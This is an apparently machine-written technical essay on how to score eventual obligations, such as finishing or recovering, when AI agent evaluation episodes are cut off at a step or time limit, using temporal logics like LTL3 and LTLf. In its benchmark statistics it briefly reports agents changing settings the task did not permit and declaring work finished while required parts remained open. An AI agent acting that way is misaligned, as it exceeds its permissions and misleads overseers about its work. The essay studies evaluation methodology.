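# Judging Eventual Obligations When AI Evaluation Episodes Are Cut Off Early

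## Eventual obligations and episodes that stop early

An eventual obligation is a requirement that something happen at some point, with no deadline. For example, an agent must complete its task, a service must recover after each fault, or a robot must eventually hold still. Evaluators test these requirements in episodes, which are single runs of an agent in an environment, and every episode must end. Suppose an agent is halfway through repairing a broken web service when the step limit ends the episode. The agent has not met the requirement but could still do so if the episode continued, and the evaluator has to score the episode anyway.

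Such cases are common enough to matter for published results. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) gave ten configurations of AI agents an hour per episode to repair faults in live business applications. In 325 of the 3,000 episodes, the agent used up the hour or its step budget (the number of actions allowed). It had already repaired the system in 8 of those, and the other 317 were scored as failures. Running out of time accounts for a quarter to a third of the failures of OpenAI's two GPT-6 models, but under a tenth for most of the others. GPT-6 Sol passed 39% of its 300 episodes, so between 46 and 61 of its failures are of this kind, more than the 15 episodes (five percentage points) by which it trails Claude Fable 5.1.

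Evaluators also disagree about how to score an episode that is cut off. If an agent has done all the work but is still double-checking it when time runs out, *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, grades whatever state the agent left behind, which may well pass. *PAST-Bench* (2026), a test of personal assistants, gives the same episode a zero, as it would if the episode had crashed.

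### How an episode ends

A trace is the recorded sequence of states or events in one episode. The horizon is the step or time limit at which the evaluator stops an episode that has not ended by itself. The cut is the last observed step of an episode stopped at the horizon.

The usual terms for the two ways an episode can end come from Gymnasium, an open-source library that gives reinforcement-learning environments a common interface. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) calls an ending a termination if it depends on the state reached, typically success or failure at the task, and a truncation if it depends on time: "The episode could keep going, but we ran out of time". By default, the library applies a time limit that truncates episodes after a set number of steps.

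Their example is a race over a fixed number of laps. The recorded laps are identical whether crossing the line terminates the episode or truncates it. If it terminates the episode, a car that would have crashed just past the line loses nothing, because the crash never happens. Under truncation, the driver should act as though the race went on, so the coming crash still counts against the car.

Older versions of the library reported termination and truncation through a single flag. According to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, most users then treated the two as the same. Of the top four search results for a tutorial on one standard learning algorithm in July 2022, only one distinguished them. The foundation was concerned about training, where the algorithm has to estimate the rewards that a truncated episode would still have brought. An evaluator who marks every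 episode that stopped without success as a "fail" conflates the two in the same way when scoring.

Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, however, counts the end of an episode as a termination rather than a truncation when the time limit is part of the task, and adds that the agent must then be able to observe how much time remains. If the requirement is "repair the service within an hour", whether the agent has met it is known by the end of the hour, but if it is just "repair the service", the end of the hour is only when the evaluator stopped observing. *Incident-Arena* falls between these cases because its instructions state the time limit but its agents have no clock of their own.

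### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists met this problem in programs that are meant to run indefinitely. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, observed that halting is abnormal for an operating system, and that correct behaviour means eventually answering every request. He treated how soon the answer must come as a separate, quantitative matter and set it aside.

The standard division of requirements into safety and liveness dates from the same year. Informally, safety means that something bad never happens, and liveness means that something good eventually happens. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) made these definitions precise. They model a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property P as the set of acceptable sequences.

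- P is a safety property if every infinite sequence outside P has a finite beginning α such that αβ lies outside P for every infinite continuation β.
- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence α has some infinite continuation β such that αβ lies in P.

So every violation of a safety property shows up at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair it. In 448 of the failures in *Incident-Arena* the agent changed a setting that the task did not permit, and a longer episode could not have undone that. For a liveness property, no finite trace is beyond rescue. An hour without a repair does not exclude a repair in the sixty-first minute. (With a deadline of one hour the requirement becomes a safety property, since missing the deadline is itself an identifiable bad event.)

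Many real requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "Touch only permitted settings until the repair is in place" requires that the agent not touch other settings before the repair, and a short trace can show the agent breaking this rule. It also requires that the repair eventually happen, and no finite trace can show that it never will.

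These definitions concern infinite sequences, but episodes are finite. For a program that terminates, Alpern and Schneider repeat its final state forever. This is harmless when nothing more was going to happen. Doing the same for a truncated episode would require the substantial assumption that the system would have stayed exactly as it was at the cutoff.

### The temporal operators and three obligations

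Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a language for statements about infinite traces. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic, and each formula is true or false at a given step of the trace.

| Formula | Read as | True at step i when |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next p | p holds at step i + 1 |
| F p | eventually p | p holds at step i or at some later step |
| G p | always p | p holds at step i and at every later step |
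| p U q | p until q | q holds at some step k ≥ i, and p holds at every step from i up to, but not including, k |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first step. Two details in the table cause problems later. "Eventually" includes the present moment, and the definition of X works only if there is a next step, so a logic for finite traces needs a special rule for the last step.

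Three obligations cover most of what evaluators ask for. Let *done* mean that the assigned task is complete, and let *ok* mean that the system is working within its normal limits.

- Finish: F *done*. At some point the task is complete.
- Recover: G(¬*ok* → F *ok*). Whenever the system is not ok, it is ok again at some later step.
- Settle: F G *ok*. From some point on, the system is ok for good.

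All three obligations are liveness properties. Whatever has gone wrong so far, they are all met if the system goes on to finish the task and then works forever. They differ in how much they demand. *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) sorts properties by how often the good thing must happen, and the obligations fall into three of its classes: at least once (finish), infinitely many times (recover), and continuously from some point on (settle).

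Recover belongs under "infinitely many times" because it is equivalent to G F *ok*, even though the formula only constrains what follows a fault. In a trace that satisfies recover, F *ok* is true at every step. If the system is ok at a step, F *ok* is true there because "eventually" includes the present. If the system is not ok, recover guarantees a later step at which it is. G F *ok* is therefore true of the whole trace. Conversely, if F *ok* is true at every step, it is true at the faulty ones, so the trace satisfies recover. On an infinite trace, G F *ok* means that *ok* holds infinitely often, because if there were a last ok step, F *ok* would be false right after it. This last inference requires a trace that never ends, which the evaluator of a cut episode does not have.

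Any service that settles also recovers, but a service that fails for one step in every ten, forever, always recovers and never settles. The difference matters in practice because in 782 of the failures that Fu and colleagues recorded, the agent's change held when the agent declared the job finished but did not survive a restart or the next occurrence of the trigger.

### A trace to judge

In this example, an agent looks after a web service and also has to install an upgrade. The label *ok* means the service answers normally, and *done* means the upgrade is in place. The trace has twelve steps. *ok* holds at every step except 3, 4, 7 and 11, and *done* first holds at step 9.

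| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ok* | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| *done* | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Now suppose the horizon had stopped the episode earlier. With the cut at step 7, the service has come back from one fault and just run into another, and the upgrade is not in place. With the cut at step 10, the upgrade is in place and the service has been healthy for three steps. With the cut at step 11, the service is down again. The agent behaves identically in all three cases, and only the horizon changes. What should the evaluator enter for finish, recover and settle at each cut?

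### Did it happen, or would it have?

The question "did the agent meet the obligation?" is hard to answer partly because it can mean either whether the event happened within the episode or whether it would have happened had the episode continued. At cut 7, the upgrade has not happened, but it would have happened two steps later. We can tell because we have all twelve steps, whereas an evaluator normally sees nothing beyond the cut.

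With recover, even the question about the record needs care. At cut 10 the service has come back from every fault so far, but the obligation also covers all future faults, and the next one comes one step later.

Both questions are legitimate. Someone who pays for an agent by the hour may care only about what it achieves in that hour, but someone who wants to know whether it can do the job at all needs to know what would happen if it continued past the horizon. They can't learn that from a score of "fail" at the horizon.

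A case from a live system shows how much the answers can differ. In *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), agents manage a running application while the benchmark injects about sixty overlapping faults in an hour. The benchmark removes each fault after four to twelve minutes and credits only repairs that took effect before then, so in practice each fault has its own horizon. In one run, an agent responded to a faulty deployment by rolling the service back at minute 65. The health check recovered by minute 70, two minutes before the benchmark removed the fault, so the repair counted. In another run, on a different application, Claude Code faced the same type of fault and reached the correct rollback at minute 52, after several failed attempts. The benchmark removed the fault at minute 54, and the repair did not count. That result is correct about the record, which shows no recovery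 before the fault was removed. If recovery had again taken up to five minutes, the rollback would have worked by about minute 57, but that is a guess based on another application, and it can't be tested because the benchmark removed the fault first.

Knowing why an episode stopped helps in judging whether the agent would have met its obligations with more time. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, had 1,053 incomplete runs. In 744 of them, the agent declared the work finished while required parts were still open; only 219 reached the limit on actions. A higher limit might help in those 219 runs, but it is unlikely to help an agent that stops of its own accord. Treating all 1,053 as cut short would therefore badly overstate how many outcomes the limit left unknown.

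Partial progress is also weak evidence of whether an agent would have succeeded with more actions. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) examined 40 failures in which a web-browsing agent had used up its actions. The furthest progress that human review could verify averaged 56.2% of the task. Eight runs had reached at least 80%, but none had reached 100%, so the required event did not happen within any of the 40 episodes. The eight look the most likely to have succeeded later, but an agent can also get stuck at 80%, and the percentage alone is not enough to tell which runs would have succeeded.

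These questions call for different kinds of evidence. Logic can show what a cut trace proves and where two scoring rules must disagree, including rules that add a third verdict for "not yet known". Finding out which rule the writer of a requirement had in mind takes studies of how people interpret a word like "eventually", and of how language models do, since they increasingly act as judges. Reading an evaluation tool's code shows which rule it applies, but not how often that choice changes a score. Experiments that give the same agents a larger step budget or a longer timeout can measure this, but only for the agents and limits tested. When the extra runs are too expensive, statistical methods developed for medical follow-up studies can use existing records to estimate how many unfinished episodes would have succeeded. These estimates assume that episodes cut off at a given moment had about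 the same chance of success as those that continued.

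## What an unfinished trace can prove

Some verdicts on a cut episode need no guess about what would have come next, because every possible continuation leads to the same answer. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (2011), built a logic around such verdicts. Their field, runtime verification, checks the trace of a running system against a formula, usually with a small program called a monitor. The logic, LTL3, has the same formulas as LTL but three possible verdicts. Let u be the finite trace recorded so far, and let uw be the infinite trace that results when u continues as w. The verdict on a formula φ after u is

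- true if uw satisfies φ for every infinite continuation w;
- false if uw satisfies φ for no infinite continuation w;
- inconclusive otherwise.

One of their examples is a C++ program that must finish initialising before it starts any thread, written ¬*spawn* U *init*. If a thread starts first, the verdict is false, and nothing the program does later can change it. If initialisation finishes first, the verdict is true, however many threads start afterwards. Until one of the two happens, the verdict is inconclusive.

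### The verdicts at cuts 7, 10 and 11

In the trace of the web service, the upgrade is not yet in place at cut 7. Finish would be met if the upgrade arrived at step 8 but not if it never arrived, so the verdict is inconclusive. At cuts 10 and 11 the verdict is true, because *done* held at step 9 and finish requires only that it hold once. The verdict would stay true even if the agent removed the upgrade at step 13. Someone who wants the upgrade to stay in place needs a different formula, F G *done*. In every trace, the verdict on finish can never be false at any cut, because the upgrade could always arrive at the next step.

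| Cut | Finish | Recover | Settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| 10 | true | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| 11 | true | inconclusive | inconclusive |

A longer recording would not help with recover and settle, because no finite trace decides either one. Take any finite trace u. If *ok* holds at every step after u, the whole trace satisfies both G F *ok* and F G *ok*. If *ok* fails at every step after u, the whole trace satisfies neither. The verdict on each formula after u is therefore inconclusive. This result covers recover because recover is equivalent to G F *ok*.

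The proof applies equally to a service that has been healthy for a million steps and to one that has been down for a million. For a real service, one of the two continuations may be very improbable or even impossible, but under LTL3, every sequence of states counts as a possible future.

LTL3 is meant for truncated runs, so it also assumes that more states would follow the last one observed. In most of the incomplete *BABA-Bench* runs, however, the agent had stopped on its own. Read literally, LTL3 makes finish inconclusive for these runs too, because some sequence of states leads from the last one to a completed task. But the agent will not take another step. An evaluator can reasonably repeat the final state forever, as Alpern and Schneider do for programs that terminate, and finish is false on that infinite trace.

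### "Inconclusive" as a missing answer

A definitive prefix is an unfinished trace after which every continuation gives the same answer. For finish, the shortest definitive prefix in the example is the first nine steps. Every longer trace that begins with those steps is also definitive, because its continuations are also continuations of the nine steps. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) prove more generally that once a monitor has output true or false, no further observation changes its output.

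Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor argue in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024), and in its extended version, *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026), that "inconclusive" is better understood as the absence of a value than as a third value. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, had placed it between the other two values and made it its own negation. In ordinary LTL, every infinite trace either satisfies a formula or does not. If the episode had continued forever, it would have got one of those two answers. "Inconclusive" means only that the record so far does not determine which, so it is not a reason to award half a point.

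In a logic with three real values, a table would give the value of "p or q" from the values of p and q. LTL3 has no such table, because joining two inconclusive formulas with "or" can produce either a true formula or an inconclusive one. Before the first step, F a and F ¬a are both inconclusive, but "F a or F ¬a" is true, because a must either hold or fail at the first step. F b and F ¬c are also both inconclusive at that point, and so is "F b or F ¬c", since b might never hold while c always does.

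The same thing can happen with parts that will never get a verdict. Consider "the service settles, or it keeps failing forever", which is F G *ok* ∨ G F ¬*ok*. By the proof above, no finite trace decides either half. The whole is true before the service starts, because every infinite trace has either finitely many faults or infinitely many. An evaluator who judged the halves separately and then combined the verdicts would leave the requirement undecided, even though it is certain to be met.

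From examples like these, Bauer and colleagues concluded in 2008 that nobody could define LTL3 inductively, with the meaning of each formula built from the meanings of its parts. Amjad and colleagues gave such a definition and called the claim refuted. They agree that verdicts alone are not enough, so they give each formula two sets, each of which can contain both finite and infinite traces. One set holds the traces that suffice to establish the formula, and the other holds those that suffice to refute it. Negation swaps the sets. The traces that establish an "and" formula are those that establish both parts. The traces that establish an "or" formula are those that establish at least one part, plus every finite trace whose infinite continuations all do so.

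The added traces explain why the two examples differ. The empty trace establishes neither F a nor F ¬a, but each of its infinite continuations establishes one or the other, so the rule for "or" adds it. The rule does not add the empty trace for "F b or F ¬c", because a continuation in which b never holds and c always holds establishes neither part. So Bauer and colleagues are right that the verdicts on the parts do not determine the verdict on the whole, and Amjad and colleagues are also right that the sets of traces for the parts do determine it.

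Amjad and colleagues also proved that the infinite traces in such a set determine its finite ones, and they checked all their proofs by computer. So LTL3 contains no information that ordinary LTL lacks, which is good support for their reading of "inconclusive".

### Rewriting the formula into what is still owed

Formula progression is a way to compute these verdicts one state at a time. It comes from research on automated planning. After each state, the monitor rewrites the formula into a new one, the residual, which the rest of the trace must satisfy. The rules are short:

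- A label such as *done* becomes true or false, depending on the current state.
- X p becomes p.
- F p becomes p′ ∨ F p, where p′ is what p itself becomes under these rules.
- G p becomes p′ ∧ G p.
- p U q becomes q′ ∨ (p′ ∧ (p U q)).
- "Not", "and" and "or" stay in place while the rules rewrite their parts.

The rule for F, applied to finish, gives "false or F *done*" at each of the first eight steps, which simplifies to F *done*. At step 9 it gives "true or F *done*", which simplifies to true, so no obligation remains.

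Recover is the formula G(¬*ok* → F *ok*), abbreviated here as R. At a healthy step there is no fault to recover from, so only R remains. At step 3, *ok* is false, so the part inside G becomes F *ok* and the residual is F *ok* ∧ R, which means the service must recover from this fault and from any later one. Step 4 adds a second F *ok*, which merges with the first. At step 5 the service is healthy again, so F *ok* becomes true and only R is left.

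Let S stand for the settle formula, F G *ok*. A healthy step turns S into G *ok* ∨ S, which means that either the current healthy stretch lasts forever or a later one does. A fault makes G *ok* false, leaving only S.

| After step | Owed for finish | Owed for recover | Owed for settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | F *done* | R | G *ok* ∨ S |
| 3, 4 | F *done* | F *ok* ∧ R | S |
| 5, 6 | F *done* | R | G *ok* ∨ S |
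| 7 | F *done* | F *ok* ∧ R | S |
| 8 | F *done* | R | G *ok* ∨ S |
| 9, 10 | nothing | R | G *ok* ∨ S |
| 11 | nothing | F *ok* ∧ R | S |
| 12 | nothing | R | G *ok* ∨ S |

If the agent must meet all three obligations, the residual at cut 7 is F *done* ∧ F *ok* ∧ R ∧ S. The agent must still install the upgrade, bring the service back from the present fault, recover from every later fault, and eventually settle.

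The residuals for recover at cuts 7 and 10 are logically equivalent, although the one at cut 7 looks worse because it includes F *ok*. Because recover is equivalent to G F *ok*, any infinite trace that satisfies R also satisfies F *ok*, so F *ok* ∧ R is equivalent to R. Similarly, G *ok* ∨ S is equivalent to S. After any number of steps, the service's remaining obligation is the same as it was at the start, so LTL3 cannot distinguish a cut during an outage from a cut during a healthy stretch. An evaluator may well want to distinguish them, but that requires something beyond the set of possible continuations.

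Amjad and colleagues proved that progression agrees with LTL3, which earlier work had asserted without proof. The verdict after u is true exactly when every infinite trace satisfies the residual, and false exactly when none does. The result depends on recognising when a residual has become trivial. For example, "X a or X ¬a" is true before the first step, but a monitor that simplifies only with the rules of propositional logic cannot reduce it to true until it has processed one state and the formula has become "a or ¬a". A weak simplifier can therefore miss a verdict or deliver it late, but it cannot deliver a wrong one.

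Bauer and colleagues instead do the difficult computation before monitoring begins. They build two automata, one that accepts the infinite traces satisfying φ and one that accepts those violating it, and run both on the trace. The verdict is false once the first automaton can't accept any continuation, true once the second can't, and inconclusive until then. This method always gives the earliest possible verdict. In the worst case, the monitor's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but the monitors they built for real specifications had about as many states as the formulas had symbols.

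### When a verdict is possible at all

A formula is monitorable, roughly, if watching the system could produce a verdict of true or false on it. In 2006, Pnueli and Zaks defined a formula as monitorable after a prefix u of the trace if some finite extension of u yields a verdict. Bauer and colleagues extended the idea to the formula as a whole. They call u an ugly prefix if neither u nor any finite extension of it yields a verdict, and a formula monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) also separates a notion that depends on the prefix from one that classifies the property as a whole. Some authors credit Pnueli and Zaks with a weaker condition on whole formulas, that at least one finite trace yields a verdict.

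The versions of monitorability differ on a formula such as X *done* ∨ G F *ok*, which is true if the upgrade is in place at step 2 or the service is healthy infinitely often. After step 1, a verdict is still possible because the upgrade could be in place at step 2, which would make the formula true. So the formula is monitorable after step 1 in Pnueli and Zaks's sense, and it also meets the weaker condition. In the example trace, the upgrade is not in place at step 2, so the formula now depends only on G F *ok*, which no finite trace can prove or disprove. The first two steps are therefore an ugly prefix, and the formula is not monitorable in Bauer and colleagues' sense.

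Finish is monitorable in all of these senses because a single step with *done* yields a verdict. Recover and settle are not monitorable in any of them, and even the empty trace is ugly for both.

But a monitorable requirement may never receive a verdict. If the agent never installs the upgrade, the monitor for finish outputs "inconclusive" forever. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) makes the same criticism of the Pnueli–Zaks definition, which keeps a verdict possible without guaranteeing one. Amjad and colleagues define a stronger version that requires a verdict on every infinite trace after finitely many steps. They prove that a property qualifies only if every trace that violates it has a finite prefix that proves the violation, and every trace that satisfies it has a finite prefix that proves satisfaction. Finish meets only the second condition, but it would meet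 both if it had a deadline.

A long run of inconclusive verdicts also means different things for different requirements. If a monitor stays inconclusive forever, the agent has met the requirement "never touch a forbidden setting" but failed the requirement "eventually finish". Bauer and colleagues give a monitorable formula, ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ G p, for which either outcome is possible. Suppose a service must run on its main server or its backup until an upgrade arrives, or else run on the main server forever. A service that stays on the main server forever meets this requirement, and one that stays on the backup forever violates it, but both produce the same endless sequence of inconclusive verdicts. So no single rule for converting "inconclusive" into a pass or a fail suits every requirement.

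Engineers often write requirements that no test run can decide. Bauer and colleagues tested their method on a public collection of specifications that other researchers had gathered from real projects. Of the 108 formulas labelled as LTL, 97 were usable. For 43 of these (44%), the monitor had a single state and could only output "inconclusive". (A later passage in the same article gives the count as 44 rather than 43.) The other 54 were all monitorable in the strict sense, so none of the 97 resembled X *done* ∨ G F *ok*, where a verdict is possible at first and then becomes impossible. The collection dates from the 1990s and covers concurrent and reactive software, so the percentage is weak evidence about AI benchmarks, where obligations to finish are probably much more common.

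### Splitting a requirement into its parts

An evaluator who can't decide a whole requirement may still be able to decide part of it. The proof of Alpern and Schneider's decomposition theorem shows how to split a given property P into a safety property and a liveness property whose intersection is P.

The safety part, written P̄, is the smallest safety property that contains P. It consists of every infinite trace whose finite prefixes all have a continuation in P. The liveness part L consists of all infinite traces except those in P̄ but not in P. The traces in both P̄ and L are therefore exactly those in P. L is a liveness property if every finite trace α has a continuation in L. If α has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, all its continuations lie outside P̄ and are therefore in L.

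P̄ is the part of the requirement that an episode can refute. Suppose the requirement is that the agent never touches a forbidden setting and the service recovers from every fault. The rule about settings is the safety part, and one forbidden change makes the verdict on the whole requirement false. Recovery is the liveness part, which no episode can refute. Finish, recover and settle are pure liveness properties, so for each of them P̄ contains every trace and no episode can refute the property.

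The split has to be this one. Alpern and Schneider also proved that, as long as there are at least two possible states, every property is the intersection of two *liveness* properties. Even "never touch a forbidden setting" can be written as two such conditions:

- The agent never touches a forbidden setting, or the service is eventually up for good.
- The agent never touches a forbidden setting, or the service is eventually down for good.

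An unfinished trace cannot refute either condition alone, because the service could still stay up for good or stay down for good after the trace ends. Together, the two conditions are equivalent to the original rule, since the service cannot do both. An evaluator who checked them separately would never catch a violation of that rule, even when the trace proves it. Nobody would write a rule this way on purpose, but the example shows that splitting a requirement into separately scored items can hide a provable violation.

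Amjad and colleagues derived the theorem from its mirror image, in which every property is the union of a part that finite traces can confirm and a part that they never can. Together, we can use the two results to sort the requirements used so far by what an episode could show. In the table, *permitted* means that the agent has changed no forbidden setting at that step.

| Requirement | Could an episode confirm it? | Could an episode refute it? |
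|---|---|---|
| F *done* (finish) | yes | no |
| G *permitted* | no | yes |
| *permitted* U *done* | yes | yes |
| Recover | no | no |
| Settle | no | no |

### The complaint that LTL3 says too little

Bauer and colleagues raised the main objection to LTL3 themselves. In 2008 they considered the requirement that a system eventually acknowledge every request. This requirement is common in practice and has the same form as recover, but its verdict is always "inconclusive", an outcome they called "quite ugly". *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2020) cites the 44% figure in arguing for a logic that can give verdicts on more formulas. The objection is stronger for scoring, because a benchmark that tested only recovery and settling would give every system the same result on every episode and so could not rank them.

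Any firmer answer has to rest on an assumption about what comes after the cut. Bauer and colleagues call a logic impartial if it gives true or false only when no continuation could lead to the opposite answer. They point out that no logic with just two values can be impartial, since it must give one of them even at cut 7, where the upgrade might or might not arrive. LTL3 already gives every verdict that impartiality allows.

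The available assumptions differ a great deal. LTLf treats the cut as the end of the trace. Four-valued monitoring keeps the definite verdicts of LTL3 and, where there is none, uses LTLf's assumption to give a provisional one. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019) observe that one almost always knows something about the system, such as a model from its design, and use that knowledge in the monitor. An evaluator who scores every timeout as a failure is either assuming that the agent would never have succeeded or applying a deadline that the requirement did not contain. Any of these may be reasonable in a given case. The reply does not make LTL3 a good scoring rule for recover or settle, but it means that a score for either depends partly on which assumption the evaluator chooses.

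The objection is weaker for finish, because every success produces a definite verdict and only the episodes without one stay open. Keeping those episodes separate also puts bounds on how much the results could have changed with more time. Suppose the task in *Incident-Arena* is simply to repair the service eventually, and the episodes that ended by themselves keep their scores. GPT-6 Sol's success rate without a limit would then be at least the 39% it scored and at most about 59%, which assumes that every episode that ran out of time or steps would have ended in a repair. Claude Fable 5.1's score under the limit falls inside that range, so the recorded episodes alone do not show which model would have repaired more services with unlimited time.

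## Rules that force a yes or no at the last step

Most benchmarks must record a pass or a fail for every episode. The simplest way to get one from logic is to treat the last recorded step as the end of time and check whether the system has met its obligation by then. LTLf, linear temporal logic on finite traces, works this way. Later work in AI follows the definition that De Giacomo and Vardi gave in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013). They took the idea from earlier research on planning and business processes, and a 1995 textbook by Manna and Pnueli already contained a version of it.

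### The clauses of LTLf

LTLf has the same formulas as LTL. Number the steps of a finite trace from 1 to n. At step i:

- a label such as *done* is true if it holds at step i;
- ¬p is true if p is not true at step i;
- p ∧ q is true if p and q are both true at step i;
- X p is true if i < n and p is true at step i + 1;
- p U q is true if q is true at some step k with i ≤ k ≤ n, and p is true at every step from i up to, but not including, k.

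F p is short for "true U p", so it requires p at some step from i to n. G p is short for ¬F ¬p, so it requires p at every step from i to n. As in LTL, a trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 1.

The bound n is the only addition to ordinary LTL. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) recovers ordinary LTL by taking an infinite trace and dropping every condition that mentions the trace's length. With the bound, the web service's agent fails the obligation to finish, F *done*, at cut 7, because the upgrade is not in place at any step up to 7. It passes at cuts 10 and 11.

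### Strong next and weak next

The rule for X must give X p a truth value at step n, even though no step follows. The version called strong next makes X p false there, whatever p is. Even "X true" is false at step n, so "¬X true" holds only at the last step, and De Giacomo and Vardi use that formula to denote the last step.

Weak next, written N p, is short for ¬X ¬p. At step n, X ¬p is false, so N p is true. At any earlier step, N p is true exactly when p is true at the following step. Strong next therefore means "there is a next step, and p holds at it", and weak next means "if there is a next step, p holds at it".

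Negation exchanges X and N, so ¬X p is equivalent to N ¬p, and ¬N p is equivalent to X ¬p. The two operators coincide on an infinite trace because it has no last step, so negation can move through X freely, as *Injecting Finiteness to Prove Completeness for Finite Linear Temporal Logic* (2021) points out. But in LTLf, ¬X p is true at the last step n and X ¬p is false. A programmer who simplifies an LTLf formula with the laws of standard LTL can therefore change an episode's score without noticing.

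"Eventually" and "always" each depend on one kind of next. F p is true now if p is true now or F p is true at the next step:

F p ≡ p ∨ X F p

At step n the second half is false, which correctly leaves just p. The law for G follows by negation. G p is ¬F ¬p, which expands to ¬(¬p ∨ X F ¬p), and this is p ∧ ¬X F ¬p. Moving the negation inward turns the strong next into a weak one:

G p ≡ p ∧ N G p

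*Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, 2014) uses these two laws to build an automaton that checks a finite trace step by step.

Swapping the two kinds of next would make every trace pass F p and fail G p. If F used the weak next, F p would be true at step n regardless of p, and therefore at every earlier step. If G used the strong next, G p would be false at step n regardless of p, and therefore at every earlier step.

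Mistakes of this kind have appeared in real specifications. Declare is a language for describing workflows by the constraints they must obey, and one of its standard patterns is meant to stop two tasks from occurring next to each other. De Giacomo and colleagues found that the usual formula, which uses a strong next, also prevents the first of the two tasks from being the last task in the workflow. No description of Declare had mentioned this. Replacing the strong next with a weak one fixes it.

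### Recover and settle become the same requirement

G F *ok* (recover) and F G *ok* (settle) are different requirements on infinite traces, but on a finite trace both are true exactly when *ok* holds at the last step.

Suppose *ok* holds at the last step, n. Then F *ok* is true at every step, because step n is either the current step or a later one, so G F *ok* is true. G *ok* is true at step n because no later steps remain, so F G *ok* is also true. Now suppose *ok* fails at step n. Then F *ok* is false at step n, so G F *ok* is false. G *ok* is false at every step, because it requires *ok* to hold from that step through step n, so F G *ok* is also false.

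The obligation to recover was originally written G(¬*ok* → F *ok*), which is still equivalent to G F *ok* here because F includes the present step. De Giacomo and Vardi proved the collapse in this general form and concluded that "no direct nesting of eventually and always connectives is meaningful" in LTLf.

| Cut | Finish | Recover | Settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | fail | fail | fail |
| 10 | pass | pass | pass |
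| 11 | pass | fail | fail |

Moving the horizon one step at a time through the twelve-step trace flips the verdict on recover and settle six times. The verdict on finish flips once, at step 9, and cannot flip back.

A settled service and an oscillating one can therefore get the same verdict. A service that fails in one step out of every ten never settles, but if the horizon falls at an arbitrary point in its cycle, LTLf passes it on settle in nine episodes out of ten. The pass rate measures the share of time the service is up, which is useful but does not show whether the faults ever stop.

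Some requirements become impossible to meet instead of easy. For example, a patrol robot might have to visit room A at least once, go to room B at some point after every visit to A, and go to A at some point after every visit to B. It can't be in both rooms at once. A robot that walks back and forth forever meets this requirement, but no finite trace does. Whichever room the robot visits last, it must still visit the other, so an evaluator using LTLf would fail every patrol robot at every horizon.

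De Giacomo and colleagues use a formula of this form to show that a checker for infinite traces can't simply be reused on finite ones. The standard infinite-trace automaton accepts the endless patrol, but the correct finite-trace automaton accepts nothing. Some planning researchers had proposed running the first automaton, with its accepting states unchanged, on finite plans.

Some formulas that mix F and G do not collapse to a condition on the last step. For example, G(*request* → F *answer*) requires that no request come after the last answer. A service passes if it answers its final request at step 5 and then sits idle through step 12, the last step. Recover collapses because the condition that triggers it, ¬*ok*, is just the absence of the response it requires.

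### Weak, neutral and strong views

Hardware engineers faced a version of this problem before LTLf was named. They test a chip design by simulating it for a limited number of clock cycles, and the simulation often stops while a request is still waiting for a reply. *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths* (Eisner, Fisman and colleagues, 2003) argued that the logic for completed runs is not enough for runs that someone stopped early. An engineer may want to require one test to continue until the design has discharged every outstanding obligation, but in another test excuse an obligation that is open only because the test was short.

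An engineer could get both by keeping two versions of each formula. The lenient version would replace p U q with a weaker "until" that doesn't require q ever to become true. Eisner and colleagues rejected this because a specification should describe the design, not the method of checking it. The same formula may be used in a proof about all infinite runs and in a thousand-cycle simulation. If engineers rewrote it whenever a test was short, they would have to keep several specifications consistent, and the lenient one would no longer require a reply.

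So they left the formula alone and defined three ways of evaluating it:

- The weak view gives the benefit of the doubt. Whatever the trace leaves open counts as true.
- The strong view counts whatever the trace leaves open as false.
- The neutral view is the ordinary finite-trace reading, the same as LTLf.

In the expansion laws, the weak view uses a weak next for both F and G, and the strong view uses a strong next for both. These choices would break LTLf if they were built into its operators, but they make sense as deliberate policies for handling doubt. Negation swaps the two views, so ¬p holds in the weak view exactly when p does not hold in the strong view.

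For the obligations here, the three views are easy to compute from the residuals of formula progression, which record what the system must still satisfy at the cut. The weak view replaces everything outstanding with true, and the strong view replaces it with false. The neutral view replaces each outstanding F with false and each outstanding G with true. At cut 7 the residual for recover is F *ok* ∧ R, where R is itself a G formula, so the neutral view gives "false and true", a fail. At cut 10 only R is left, so it gives a pass. LTL3 gives the same verdict at both cuts, whereas the neutral verdicts differ because they treat the trace as ending at the cut.

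| Obligation | Weak view | Neutral view | Strong view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | always passes | passes if *done* has held by the cut | passes if *done* has held by the cut |
| Recover | always passes | passes if *ok* holds at the cut | always fails |
| Settle | always passes | passes if *ok* holds at the cut | always fails |

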